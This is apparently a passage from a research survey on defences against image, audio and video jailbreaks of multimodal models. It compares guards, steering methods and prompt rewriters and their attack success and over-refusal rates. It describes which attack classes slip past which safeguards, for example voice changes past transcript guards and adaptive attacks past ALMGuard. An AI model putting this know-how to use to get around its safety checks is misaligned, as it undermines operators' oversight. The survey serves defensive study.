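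In SafeRI, a small classifier reads the last layer's vector and estimates the risk. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, SafeRI switches on a safety adapter for the next eight tokens, and each further estimate above 0.8 restarts the count. The adapter starts one token late because the model has already calculated the current token's probabilities by the time the classifier makes its estimate.

The adapter is a small set of extra weights in the model's middle five layers. For a layer with original weights W, the model uses

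$$W+g\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where A and B are small trained matrices, r is their rank, α scales their effect, and g is 1 when the adapter is on and 0 when it is off. With g at 0, the model calculates its next token exactly as it did before.

To train SafeRI, Ma and colleagues took unsafe answers from SPA-VL and cut each one just before the harmful part. They then added a short passage that changes direction, followed by a safe continuation. The classifier learns to recognise the cut-off point, and the adapter learns to write what follows it.

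SafeRI was compared on Qwen3.5-9B with two alternatives: the same adapter left on permanently, and preference training (DPO). Higher scores are better in every column. The safety average covers five tests, including XSTest, which penalises both harmful answers and needless refusals.

| Setting | Safety average | XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 86.6 | 90.5 | 67.9 |
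| Adapter always on | 89.4 | 81.3 | 60.4 |
| DPO | 88.9 | 86.9 | 45.0 |
| SafeRI | 88.9 | 90.5 | 67.6 |

SafeRI got most of the safety gain of a permanent adapter with almost no loss of general ability, which is good evidence for intervening selectively. The gain was small, partly because the model was already fairly safe. The method also transferred unevenly to other models. On Llama3.2-Vision-11B, the safety average rose by less than a point and the XSTest score fell from 89.6 to 85.5.

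SafeRI helped only slightly on questions whose safety depends on the picture. On MSSBench, which pairs each question with safe and unsafe scenes, it raised accuracy from 52.3% to 56.9%. A model that answered every question helpfully would score 50%.

The classifier seems to respond to the answer as well as the question. Given safe and unsafe beginnings of answers to the same prompts, it flagged 92% of the unsafe ones, and 88.5% of its flags were correct. Checking every token increased the time per answer from 7.5 to 8.9 seconds on a small set of harmful requests.

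### Access, text-only attacks and model size

JRS-Rem has to read and change the model's internal representations. A company can do this with a model it runs itself, but a customer using a commercial model through an API usually can't. FlowGuard needs less access because it works from next-word probabilities. On GPT-4.1-mini, whose API returns only the most likely words, the average ASR with FlowGuard was 10.4%.

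JRS-Rem has a more basic problem with text-only jailbreaks. It corrects the shift that an image causes, so it has nothing to correct when a request is typed in code without an image. SafeRI can monitor any answer, but it barely affected one text-only attack on Qwen3.5-9B, lowering the attack success rate after ten attempts from 25.3% to 24.1%. An operator would still need a separate defence against harmful requests in typed code.

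Wei and colleagues tested JRS-Rem only on models with up to 19 billion parameters, the largest of which was an older model. Yeon and colleagues tested FlowGuard, which detects attacks, on a 70-billion-parameter model, where the average ASR was 7.9%, but this doesn't show that subtracting one direction would stop an attack in a model that large. Developers of video generators instead have to correct the cross-attention that carries the prompt into the picture at every step.

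## Does the model fail to see the harm, or see it and fail to refuse?

ShiftDC and JRS-Rem are based on competing explanations of why images weaken refusals. One explanation, which can be called perception failure, is that the image keeps the model from recognizing that the request is harmful. The other, refusal failure, is that the model recognizes the harm and answers anyway.

| | Perception failure | Refusal failure |
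|---|---|---|
| Harmful request as text | the model registers the harm and usually refuses | the same |
| What an image changes | the request looks harmless to the model | the harm no longer triggers a refusal |
| Internal state during a jailbreak | close to the state for a harmless request | distinct from both harmless and refused requests |
| What a defender should repair | the judgement of harm | the link between that judgement and refusal |

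### The evidence for perception failure

Zou and colleagues, who developed ShiftDC, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from one layer's vector whether a request is harmful. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, probes trained and tested on text were about 90% accurate at the middle layers. With images, accuracy was about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When probes trained on text were applied to inputs with images, they labelled about 70% of the harmful inputs as safe.

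The text versions in this comparison kept the typed question and replaced the picture with a caption written by the model under test. The model described the picture well enough for a probe to find the harm in the description, so it could make out what the picture showed. Perception failure must therefore mean that the model doesn't treat the content as harmful until it appears in words.

A weak probe result doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a linear probe can miss a distinction that the model encodes in a more complicated way. This probe was also trained on only 128 harmful requests, each with three kinds of image. Zou and colleagues tested the question more directly by asking several models whether each request was harmful. The models were less accurate with images than with text, and ShiftDC brought their accuracy back to about the text level.

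Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) also blame the image in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*. They find vision-language models easy to attack but also seemingly easy to defend, because simple defences bring the attack success rate (ASR) on standard benchmarks close to zero. They attribute the low ASR partly to over-refusal, since the defended models often refused even to caption harmless pictures. The scoring was also unreliable. Keyword matching and Llama Guard agreed on which attacks had worked about as often as chance would predict, and telling models to apologise after answering cut the measured ASR on FigStep to nearly zero.

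To explain the easy attacks, Guo and colleagues plotted the last layer's vectors for harmful and harmless instructions. The two groups were clearly separate when the model received text alone, but mixed when it also received an image. However, each point in the image plots is an average over all the words and image vectors. If a question has 20 words and the image has 500 vectors, the words contribute less than 4% of that average, so a distinction in the text could disappear from the plot and still be available to the model.

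### The dispute over test data

Wei and colleagues, who developed JRS-Rem, object that the case for perception failure depends on implicitly harmful data, in which the typed question contains no harmful words and only the image conveys the harm. Moving the harm into the image means rewording the question, so the milder wording, rather than the image, might cause a harmful answer. The image may also fail to convey the harm at all, because fraud and privacy violations, unlike bombs, are hard to depict. Wei and colleagues therefore use explicitly harmful data, which keeps the harmful request in the text and adds an image.

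The point about wording is valid against any study that compares an original request with a reworded one. It is weaker against Zou and colleagues' probes, because the picture and caption versions contained the same reworded question. It hardly applies to Guo and colleagues, who used VLGuard's safe images, so any harm was in the question. The point about abstract harms does apply to Zou and colleagues' probes, because the test requests included fraud and privacy violations, although two of the three image types also spelled out the harmful phrase.

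Explicit data has the opposite weakness, because the text already states the harm and any sign that the model recognises it may come from the text alone. *VLSBench* (2024) calls this overlap visual safety information leakage, and gives the example of a picture of a gun paired with a question that mentions the gun. Explicit data can show that an image makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful request stated in words, but not that the model recognises harm in a picture. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers tested different things.

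### The evidence for refusal failure

Adding a blank image to the written requests in HADES raised the jailbreak success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13%. The words stayed the same, so rewording can't be the cause. But Zou and colleagues found that blank images also move the model's representation towards the harmless side, as perception failure predicts, so the increase doesn't favour refusal failure over perception failure.

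Adding a blank image also has a much smaller effect on newer models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten of them on 472 harmful written requests. The blank image lowered the refusal rate by 5.5 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 7.4 on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. It raised the rate by 10 points on Qwen3-VL-2B and changed it by less than four on the other seven. They chose requests that models usually refuse as text, so a blank image might have more effect on borderline requests.

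Wei and colleagues trained probes to classify LLaVA-1.5-7B's inputs as harmless, refused or jailbroken, and the probes were almost perfect at the middle and deep layers. This suggests that images don't jailbreak the model by making harmful requests look harmless, because the jailbroken inputs should then have been mixed in with the harmless ones.

This doesn't prove that the model recognizes harm. The 3,000 harmless inputs came from LLaVA's training data and the 7,290 harmful ones from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, so the groups also differ in subject, phrasing and image style, and a probe could use any of these differences to separate them. Li and colleagues warn that a probe trained on harmful and safe content may learn to detect content such as weapons instead of the model's safety mechanism. Zou and colleagues also took their harmless examples from LLaVA's data, but they converted them into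 the same image formats as the harmful ones, which may be one reason their probes did so much worse.

The separation between refused and jailbroken inputs is even less surprising, because this vector determines the first word of the answer and so should differ depending on whether the model is about to apologise or comply.

Many of the jailbroken answers contained safety warnings. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave instructions for hacking and then added that hacking is illegal. The warning suggests that the model detected the harm, though it may have done so late, in response to its own answer.

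The count of warnings is probably too high, because Wei and colleagues searched for phrases such as "please note that" and "it is essential to", which are common in harmless instructions. The hacking answer uses "it is essential to" in a step about avoiding detection, and the search would count that as a warning.

Whether a model gives a warning may also depend on the kind of harm. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of over-refusal and robustness, found that most models answered its defamation examples directly and without warnings. It interprets this as a failure to recognise the risk, which supports the view that models fail to see at least one abstract harm.

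Wei and colleagues also took harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused and pushed the model's representation along the jailbreak direction, without changing the text or image. A push half as large as the average shift in a successful jailbreak turned 67.7% of the refusals into jailbreaks, and a push 1.5 times as large as the average shift turned 80.1%. Pushes of the same size in a random direction turned at most 1.6%.

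This is the best evidence of the four because it shows that the direction affects refusal, not just that the two are correlated. It doesn't show whether the model recognises the harm after the push. If the model recognised the harm less clearly in the requests it answered than in those it refused, the jailbreak direction would include some loss of recognition. To rule this out, Wei and colleagues would need to measure recognition again after the push.

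### Recognition without refusal in other models

Studies of written prompts show that models can fail to refuse harmful requests even without an image. *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies language models that skip some layers to save computation, examined 200 harmful prompts. For 62 of them, the internal signal already indicated harm at layer 20, but the model gave a harmful answer. *HARC* (2026) measured separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. They were closely linked in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones, so an attack might suppress refusal while the harm signal remains.

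The most relevant evidence on harm that is only visible comes from video. In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to label and summarise harmful videos, and the labels were 81% to 96% accurate. When asked harmless-looking questions about harmful videos, the models gave harmful answers 48.3% of the time, compared with 35.8% for openly harmful questions. In all six models, the combination of a harmful video and a harmless-looking question produced a weaker internal refusal signal than harmful text did.

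The models described the videos in response to a separate prompt, so the test shows they could recognise the content, but not that they did so while answering the other questions. Zhang and colleagues then changed the prompt so that each model had to state the visual evidence and consider it before deciding whether to answer, and the average ASR fell to 0.8%. They see the drop as support for refusal failure, but it would also fit perception failure, because stating the evidence may have led the models to judge the videos harmful when they hadn't before. A prompt like this might also make models refuse questions about harmless videos.

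Results for still images are similar. Li and colleagues paired harmful images with a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown. Refusal rates ranged from 10.4% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% on Qwen3.5-9B. When the image contained the harmful request as text, the range was 61.7% to 100%.

They also located a small group of neurons in each model, 88 on average, that contribute to refusing harmful text. Disabling them cut refusals of the harmful images by about 20 percentage points on average, so these refusals depend partly on the same neurons. They found no comparable group for images. Harmful text therefore seems to trigger refusal more readily than harmful images do, but we can't tell from a low refusal rate alone whether a model failed to detect the harm or detected it and didn't refuse.

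### A guard can miss what the model reads

In *Blind, Not Weak*, the target model itself produced the transcripts that let text guards block image attacks, so it could read requests that its guard could not. Zhang and colleagues found the same with InternVL3-8B as the target, where transcripts again raised LlamaGuard-3's block rate on harmful images by 70 percentage points.

A single system can therefore have both problems, with a guard that misses the harm and a model that detects it but answers anyway. Fixing the guard would not strengthen the model's refusals, which matters whenever a harmful request gets past the guard.

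A block doesn't prove that a guard model recognized the harm either, as LlamaGuard-3's reaction to code wrappers showed. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues discarded a similar result for WildGuard, which blocked 25 of 100 harmful requests in one encoding but blocked harmless requests in that encoding more often. Tests of a model's refusals also need to check how often it refuses harmless requests in the same encoding.

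### Which defence each diagnosis favours

If jailbreaks succeed mainly because the model fails to recognise the harm, defenders should help it judge the image. They can convert the image to words, train the model on harmful images, or use ShiftDC to correct its judgement of harm. A detector that looks inside the model for signs that it has recognised harm would find little.

If refusal failure is the main problem, that detector becomes much more promising, because the signal is already there. Defenders could also use JRS-Rem or train the model to refuse when that signal is present. Training it to recognise more kinds of harmful image would help less.

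The success of a defence is weak evidence for the diagnosis behind it. Replacing the image with a caption should help whether the model fails to see the harm or sees it and fails to refuse, since it removes whatever effect the image had. JRS-Rem's advantage over ShiftDC on HADES doesn't settle the question either, since the two methods used harmful examples from different datasets.

### An experiment that could decide

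A better test would measure recognition and refusal separately, on the same input and while the model is answering:

1. Match each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject and in similar words. Present both with no image, a blank image, a harmless image and a harmful one. Li and colleagues' test set already varies the image and the question separately, but its harmless questions are unrelated to the harmful ones.
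2. Train a probe for harm on the matched text. Check it on image inputs that the model refuses, because a probe trained on text may fail on image inputs simply because their vectors are unfamiliar.
3. Apply the probe to the jailbroken inputs.
4. Strengthen the harm signal and the refusal signal one at a time, and see which restores refusal without affecting the harmless requests.

If the model fails to see the harm, jailbroken inputs should look like their harmless partners, and strengthening the harm signal should restore refusal. If it sees the harm but fails to refuse, the probe should still detect the harm, and only strengthening the refusal signal should help.

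The result may well depend on whether the text states the harm or only the picture conveys it. When the text states it, it is more plausible that the model sees the harm and fails to refuse, since the words are still in the prompt and some jailbroken answers explicitly acknowledge the harm. When only the picture conveys it, the evidence is mixed. Models described harmful videos accurately and still gave harmful answers, but the defamation results suggest that they sometimes miss more abstract harms. The experiment should therefore report each kind of harm separately. It should also include current models as well as LLaVA-1.5-7B, since much of the evidence in this dispute comes from that one model.

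## Defences for models that take speech and other sound

An audio-language model accepts spoken requests and questions about recordings. A transcript keeps only the words, so the more an attack relies on other features of the recording, the less a transcript helps the defender.

### What sound adds to the words

The May 2026 survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* lists embedding attacks as a fourth class, alongside attacks that change the wording, the voice or the recording. Embedding attacks alter the encoder's output or the speech units that the language model receives, usually with some access to the model's internals.

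Speaking a harmful request can weaken a model's refusals even without an attack. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) put 246 harmful requests to 12 models in *JALMBench*. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 21.5% of the spoken versions and 17.0% of the typed ones. Non-US accents tended to raise the rate, probably because they are rarer in the training data.

Some recordings are harmful for reasons other than their words. A clip may contain gunfire or screams, or a cloned voice may make a public figure appear to spread a false story.

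### Borrowed defences in 2025

In 2024, SpeechGuard proposed a defence for audio-language models that adds random noise to recordings to disrupt an attacker's small, optimised changes. Peng and colleagues knew of no defence designed for these models when they published JALMBench in May 2025, so they tested five general-purpose ones. Some add a safety instruction to the prompt, and others filter the answer.

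The best safety instruction lowered the average attack success rate by 19.6 percentage points, and the best filter lowered it by 18.0. The instructions also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Without a defence, the strongest attack succeeded 96.2% of the time, so attacks could still often succeed after reductions of this size. Researchers have since published several more defences built for audio.

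### Transcribing the speech and screening the text

Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, screen a transcript but add a separate check on the sound:

1. Whisper, an open speech-recognition model, transcribes the recording.
2. A text guard scores the transcript for risks such as fraud and harassment.
3. In parallel, a small classifier scores the recording for dangerous sounds and for features of the voice, such as whether it resembles a child's or a public figure's.
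4. A set of rules combines the scores. One rule might block a public figure's voice only if the words also contain misinformation.

An operator can change the rules without retraining either classifier. To prepare the text guard for transcription errors, Kang and colleagues converted some of its training text to speech and back. Training the guard only on English examples improved its results in all 17 languages they tested.

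On the speech in its own benchmark, AudioGuard classified both the words and the sound correctly 83.2% of the time. Gemini 3, prompted to act as a guard, did so 35.7% of the time, mostly because it missed features of the voice. The gap was much smaller on Jailbreak-AudioBench, an outside set of audio jailbreaks, where AudioGuard scored 89.3% and Gemini 3 scored 86.2%. AudioGuard's sound classifier therefore seems more useful for rules about voices and noises than for ordinary jailbreaks.

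The text guard, judging only the words, was right 93.6% of the time on the benchmark's speech. This is encouraging for transcription, because Kang and colleagues had left out unsafe recordings that an ordinary transcript filter already caught. But the exact figures need some caution, because for one set of recordings the paper reports 79.0% accuracy for the sound classifier and 89.0% for the whole system, which should be impossible if the system has to get both the words and the sound right.

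### Training a guard on sound

In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a guard that judges the recording itself together with the typed question.

SALMONN-Guard is built on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts text and audio. Its training set, made for the guard, has 8,545 harmful and 1,828 harmless examples. The harmful ones contain overlapping speakers, disturbing background sounds or conversations about a harmful request. The guard was trained on the whole set three times, then five more times on the conversations alone, which were the hardest to learn. Training adjusted the audio encoder as well as the language model. In use, the guard either refuses a request or passes it to the main model.

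| Recording | ASR, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | ASR, SALMONN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping speakers | 99.8% | 37.3% | 12.9% |
| Harmful background sound | 100% | 88.6% | 5.2% |
| Conversation | 87.0% | 63.9% | 14.1% |

The guard's overall ASR was 11.3%. (The paper's abstract says about 20%, but the three results average to the lower figure when weighted by the number of recordings.)

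Only the conversation test measures jailbreaks in the usual sense. In the other two, the tester asks whether a recording is suitable for some purpose, and an attack succeeds if the model fails to notice the harmful content. SALMONN-Guard was trained on recordings of these kinds and the other models were not, so a large advantage is unsurprising. Its results on two sets of attacks absent from its training are better evidence. The attack success rates were 0% and 3%, compared with 13.4% and 23.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

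SALMONN-Guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings. Yang and colleagues designed those recordings as controls for the first two tests, so the result provides little evidence about whether the guard would block a harmless conversation about a dangerous subject.

Developers can also train the audio-language model itself. Yang, Qu and colleagues warn in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* that ordinary supervised fine-tuning makes such models refuse too many harmless requests. Their alternative, RRS, reshapes the model's internal representations during training.

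### Adding a protective signal

An attacker can optimise a small change to a recording so that the model complies. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, use the same technique in reverse, to find a change that makes the model refuse:

1. They convert each recording into a Mel-spectrogram, which shows the energy in 128 frequency bands over time.
2. For each band, they measure how strongly a change affects refusal of jailbreaks and how strongly it affects speech recognition.
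3. They keep the 48 bands with the highest ratio of the first effect to the second.
4. They optimise a single signal within those bands, using 50 harmful spoken requests altered by three kinds of attack.
5. The operator adds this signal to every recording the model receives.

If M(x) is the spectrogram of recording x and f is the model, the fourth step solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(M(x)+m\odot\delta),\,y_{\text{safe}}\big)\right]\quad\text{with}\quad \|m\odot\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

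Here δ is the protective signal, m is 1 in the chosen bands and 0 elsewhere, and ε limits the signal's strength. The loss is low when the model is likely to give the fixed refusal y_safe.

ALMGuard cut the average attack success rate across four open models from 53.5% to 4.6% for one attack that optimises the audio and from 68.5% to 7.8% for another. It was much less effective against spoken persuasion, where the rate fell only from 41.2% to 36.0%. That attack depends on the words, and ALMGuard alters the frequency bands that matter least for understanding them.

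ALMGuard does little damage to ordinary speech because it limits its signal to chosen bands. On the open model Qwen2-Audio, the share of words transcribed wrongly rose from 6.9% to 8.7%, compared with 26.9% when the signal covered every band. Plain random noise, the idea behind SpeechGuard, raised it to 12.1%. Noise was almost as effective as ALMGuard against one of the optimised attacks on this model. On LLaMA-Omni, however, noise lowered that attack's success rate only from 78.1% to 54.8%, while ALMGuard lowered it to 2.9%.

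ALMGuard's advantage shrank when the attacker knew the protective signal and optimised the attack with it in place. About 66% of attacks on LLaMA-Omni then succeeded. Jin and colleagues describe this as strong resistance because the other defences did worse, but an operator could not rely on ALMGuard if the signal became known.

### Correcting the internal state

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, first tried steering methods from text models on Qwen2-Audio. Moving the internal representation of a harmful spoken request towards the average for harmless ones raised the attack success rate from 51.6% to 84.0%. They conclude that directions measured from speech are unreliable. A simpler explanation may be that this move makes a harmful request look harmless, which is the shift that ShiftDC removes for images. But moving representations from compliance towards refusal also failed,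 which is harder to explain this way.

Their own method, SARSteer, gets its direction from text. They add a typed refusal to harmful spoken requests and measure the average change, v, in the model's representation. They then find the ten main directions, U, in which representations of harmless requests vary, and remove that part of v:

$$v_{\perp}=(I-UU^{\top})\,v$$

Adding a small multiple of the result to the model's representations lowered the attack success rate on a spoken version of FigStep's requests from 51.6% to 10.8%. The average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the acceptance rate on harmless ones rose from 70.2% to 80.0%.

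AEGIS, from September 2026, applies its correction only to requests that seem risky. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, leave the original model's weights unchanged and train two additions together:

1. A small classifier uses the vector from a middle layer to estimate the risk, g, as a number between 0 and 1.
2. If g exceeds a threshold, AEGIS switches on safety adapters in the later layers. Each changes the layer's vector h to h + αgB(Ah), where A and B are small trained matrices.
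3. AEGIS increases the strength α until the model shows a set sign of refusal.

Across six models and three sets of attacks, AEGIS reduced the average attack success rate from 17.9% to 0.4%. When Liao and colleagues left the tested set of attacks out of training, the average was 2.6%. The classifier also limits over-refusal of harmless requests, which rose on Qwen2-Audio by 5.3 points with AEGIS and by 21.9 points with the adapters always on.

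Since AEGIS strengthens the correction until the model refuses, its success depends mostly on the classifier. A fixed refusal whenever g is high might work about as well, but Liao and colleagues do not report that comparison. They measured over-refusal on clean synthetic speech, so a classifier that reacted to the unusual sound of attack recordings would still do well on this test. Speech with background noise, strong accents and several speakers would be a harder test.

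AEGIS also offers evidence on whether models fail to recognise harm or recognise it but fail to refuse. Probes could distinguish jailbroken recordings from harmless ones in the middle and late layers, yet refusal words remained very unlikely. Liao and colleagues interpret this as a failure to refuse, but the probes might be detecting how the recordings sound. Lin and colleagues found that harmful and harmless speech differed even in the earliest layers, where a model is unlikely to have worked out what a request means.

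### The defences on the same model

Liao and colleagues retested several of these defences on Qwen2-Audio. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on three sets of attacks and the percentage-point change in over-refusal. AEGIS was tested on a set it had not been trained on.

| Defence | AJailBench | Part of JALMBench | Conversations | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
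| Transcription with Whisper | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | +1.4 |
| Safety instruction | 9.7% | 27.0% | 33.9% | +12.0 |
| RRS | 11.6% | 26.3% | 38.7% | +11.3 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 |
| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 |

AEGIS did best, but its developers ran the comparison and retrained the other methods on their own data. ALMGuard's poor result partly reflects the choice of attacks, many of which depend on wording or on several speakers. SARSteer's over-refusal is harder to reconcile with its developers' results. They measured refusals on harmless requests similar to those they had used to build the correction, so the correction may work much less well on unfamiliar ones.

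### Two simple defences on ten open models

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* compares VoiceShield, a guard built on Whisper, with a written instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests. It reports averages over ten open models, each given 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests.

| Test | No defence | VoiceShield | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain spoken request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
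| ASR, openly worded jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| ASR, role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| ASR, request among harmless ones | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| ASR, changes of voice | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| ASR, edits to the recording | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the openly worded jailbreaks but did much less against plain harmful requests, so it may partly be responding to the typical wording of a jailbreak. It hardly affected the attack that changes the voice. That attack counts as a success if any of 20 versions works, which makes it harder to stop than attacks that get one attempt. Some versions were in other languages, so a guard's weakness in those languages could be mistaken for a weakness against changed voices.

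The safety instruction lowered the attack success rate (ASR) much further, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. The increase in refusals varied a lot between models. On MiDashengLM-7B, the average ASR fell from 32.0% to 10.7%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 5% to 14%. On Audio Flamingo 3, the ASR fell from 26.0% to 1.0%, but refusals rose from 6% to 53%.

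Neither defence added much delay. VoiceShield took 0.14 seconds per request, and blocking a request saved the time the model would have spent answering. The safety instruction seemed to make answers faster by making them shorter, but this comparison covers only the two requests that all ten models still answered. AudioGuard, which transcribes the whole recording, took 1.42 seconds in its developers' tests, a noticeable pause in a spoken conversation.

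### Where a transcript is enough

Transcribing the audio is often enough of a defence when the harm is in the words. In the tests on Qwen2-Audio, transcription cut the attack success rate on conversations from 42.5% to 3.2%, so defending against these attacks may not require a guard trained on sound. But it raised the rate on the JALMBench recordings from 16.7% to 31.1%, possibly because a clean transcript made some requests easier for the model to understand. The test appears to have had no guard to screen the transcript, so it shows the effect of transcription alone.

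Changes of voice may also be less of a problem for transcription than the survey's attack success rates suggest. Before its attack tests, the survey used Whisper to check samples of the altered speech. The average error was below 6% in nine of the ten languages, and edited English recordings had an average word error rate of 1.9%. A text guard that worked in those languages would have received most requests almost word for word, whatever the accent or emotion. The survey did not test such a guard, and speech that the model recognises more accurately than the transcriber would remain a risk.

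Transcription fails as a defence when the harm is in a background sound or the identity of the voice, because the transcript contains neither. A transcript also can't reveal an optimised signal. Sending the model only the transcript stops that signal from affecting the model directly, but it also removes the tone and sounds that many users want the model to hear.

### Commercial voice models

Independent tests of commercial models give mixed results. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio resisted most attacks adapted from text but not the strongest audio attack. In Yang and colleagues' tests, conversational attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 63.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, even with its safeguards on. Newer models have since replaced all three.

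Yang and colleagues blame safeguards that check only text. Their results are consistent with that, but outside tests measure a product as a whole, so they can't show which safeguards the developer uses or which one failed. A live voice assistant may also have checks that API tests don't reach, so these percentages are a poor guide to the risk in a finished product.

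## Video generators: rewriting the prompt before anything is generated

In prompt rewriting, a language model checks each prompt before it reaches the video generator and edits any it flags as likely to lead to a harmful video. Editing a few sentences takes much less computation than generating a video that a filter then throws away. The method also requires no access to the generator's internals, so an operator can use it with a closed commercial service.

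Rewriting can also give the user a video instead of a refusal. For example, a rewriter can turn a request for a fight into one for a tense argument. *Pulling The REINS* (2026), which proposes a defence inside the generator, describes existing safeguards as two limited extremes, with prompt filters blocking requests outright and output filters discarding finished videos.

Some evidence for this comes from a deployed image service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares a standard mode with a "thinking" mode, which OpenAI trained to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. OpenAI tested both on prompts written to produce prohibited images:

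| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share of those caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share of those caught by either check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe outcomes overall | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Thinking mode produced far fewer prohibited images, but the checks caught a smaller share of them, so almost as many got through as without it. The requests that thinking mode failed to make safe may have been the ones that looked most harmless, which would also be hard for a prompt check to catch. Video makes this harder because the generator has to invent events as well as a scene.

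### Harm that the prompt leaves out

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, use a prompt for "two men in a heated argument in a parking lot" as an example of temporally emergent risk. The model must generate several seconds of video, and a plausible way to continue an argument is to escalate it. The men may raise their voices, make aggressive gestures and finally come to blows, although the user never asked for violence.

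A keyword filter can't catch this prompt because none of its words belong on a blocklist. Adding "argument" to the list would block many ordinary scenes and still miss the next prompt of this kind. A classifier that scores the wording for toxicity has the same problem. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword filter on two of the temporal categories in T2VSafetyBench, where it blocked only 4.0% of prompts.

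Zou and colleagues define two ways in which a video with frames v₁ to v_T can be unsafe:

$$R_{\text{stat}}=\max_{t}\,S_{\text{stat}}(v_t),\qquad R_{\text{dyn}}=\max_{t_1\le t_2}\,S_{\text{dyn}}(v_{t_1:t_2})$$

A video is unsafe if a single frame is harmful, or if a stretch of frames is harmful when viewed in order. In the parking-lot case, one frame showing a punch would be enough to make the video unsafe, so checking the frames could detect the harm even though checking the prompt could not.

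The aim is to find a new prompt for which both values are 0 while changing the request as little as possible. Calculating either value requires generating the video, so a prompt-level defence has to predict the video from the text.

### T2VShield: tracing the risk and showing examples

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *T2VShield*, combine prompt rewriting with a check of the finished video. In their main tests, the open vision-language model LLaVA does the rewriting in four steps:

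1. It explains what the prompt says and what the user seems to want.
2. It lists the risky elements and a way to deal with each.
3. It removes or replaces those elements, or describes them more abstractly, and keeps the harmless parts.
4. It checks the new prompt for remaining risk. Only a prompt that passes goes forward.

Liang and colleagues noticed that models often rewrote badly when they had only abstract safety instructions to follow. They therefore built a store of 143 harmless and 717 harmful videos with written descriptions, all from SafeWatch, and gave the rewriter relevant examples. The similarity between two stored videos i and j is

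$$\text{sim}(i,j)=0.7\cos(t_i,t_j)+0.3\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

where t is the vector for a video's description and v is the average vector for four of its frames. When a prompt arrives, the system finds harmful examples with similar descriptions, giving some preference to those that closely resemble other harmful examples. For each one, it then finds the most similar harmless video. The rewriter can compare the two and see what makes one version of a scene acceptable and the other not.

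They used 280 jailbreak prompts to measure the effect of each part of the defence on Open-Sora, an open generator. Without any defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was 52.9%.

| Set-up | ASR |
|---|---|
| LLaVA alone | 51.1% |
| LLaVA with the four steps | 44.7% |
| LLaVA with the four steps and examples | 29.7% |
| Full system, including the check of the video | 22.4% |

The examples lowered the ASR by 15 points and the four-step reasoning by about six. It is less clear that choosing the examples requires such an elaborate method. In a separate comparison, retrieving examples by similarity alone gave an ASR of 31.4%, and the full retrieval method gave 26.3%. A difference of about five points doesn't mean much here, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The set-up that scored 26.3% appears to be the same one that scored 29.7% in the table, and the main results put the full system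 at 17.2% instead of 22.4%.

T2VShield's rewriter checks the prompt as a whole for risk but has no separate step for predicting how the scene will develop. TrajShield, from May 2026, adds such a step.

### How TrajShield works

TrajShield uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, to write a short forecast of the video and then edits the forecast. It begins by splitting the prompt into three parts:

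- **Scene.** The people, the place and the visual style, none of which should change during the video.
- **Action sequence.** What happens at the beginning, the midpoint and the end. If the user described only the beginning, the language model fills in the most plausible continuation.
- **Intent.** The user's creative goal in general terms, such as showing a tense confrontation.

The language model then gives each moment three risk scores between 0 and 1. Content risk measures whether the moment is harmful by itself. Transition risk measures whether the change from the previous moment is a step towards harm, even if neither moment is harmful alone. Prospective risk measures whether the scene would become harmful if it continued.

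If k is the moment and c, t and p stand for content, transition and prospective risk, the overall score is the largest of the three:

$$r_k=\max\left(r_k^{(c)},\,r_k^{(t)},\,r_k^{(p)}\right)$$

TrajShield looks for the earliest moment at which this score exceeds a threshold τ:

$$t_r=\min\{k : r_k>\tau\}$$

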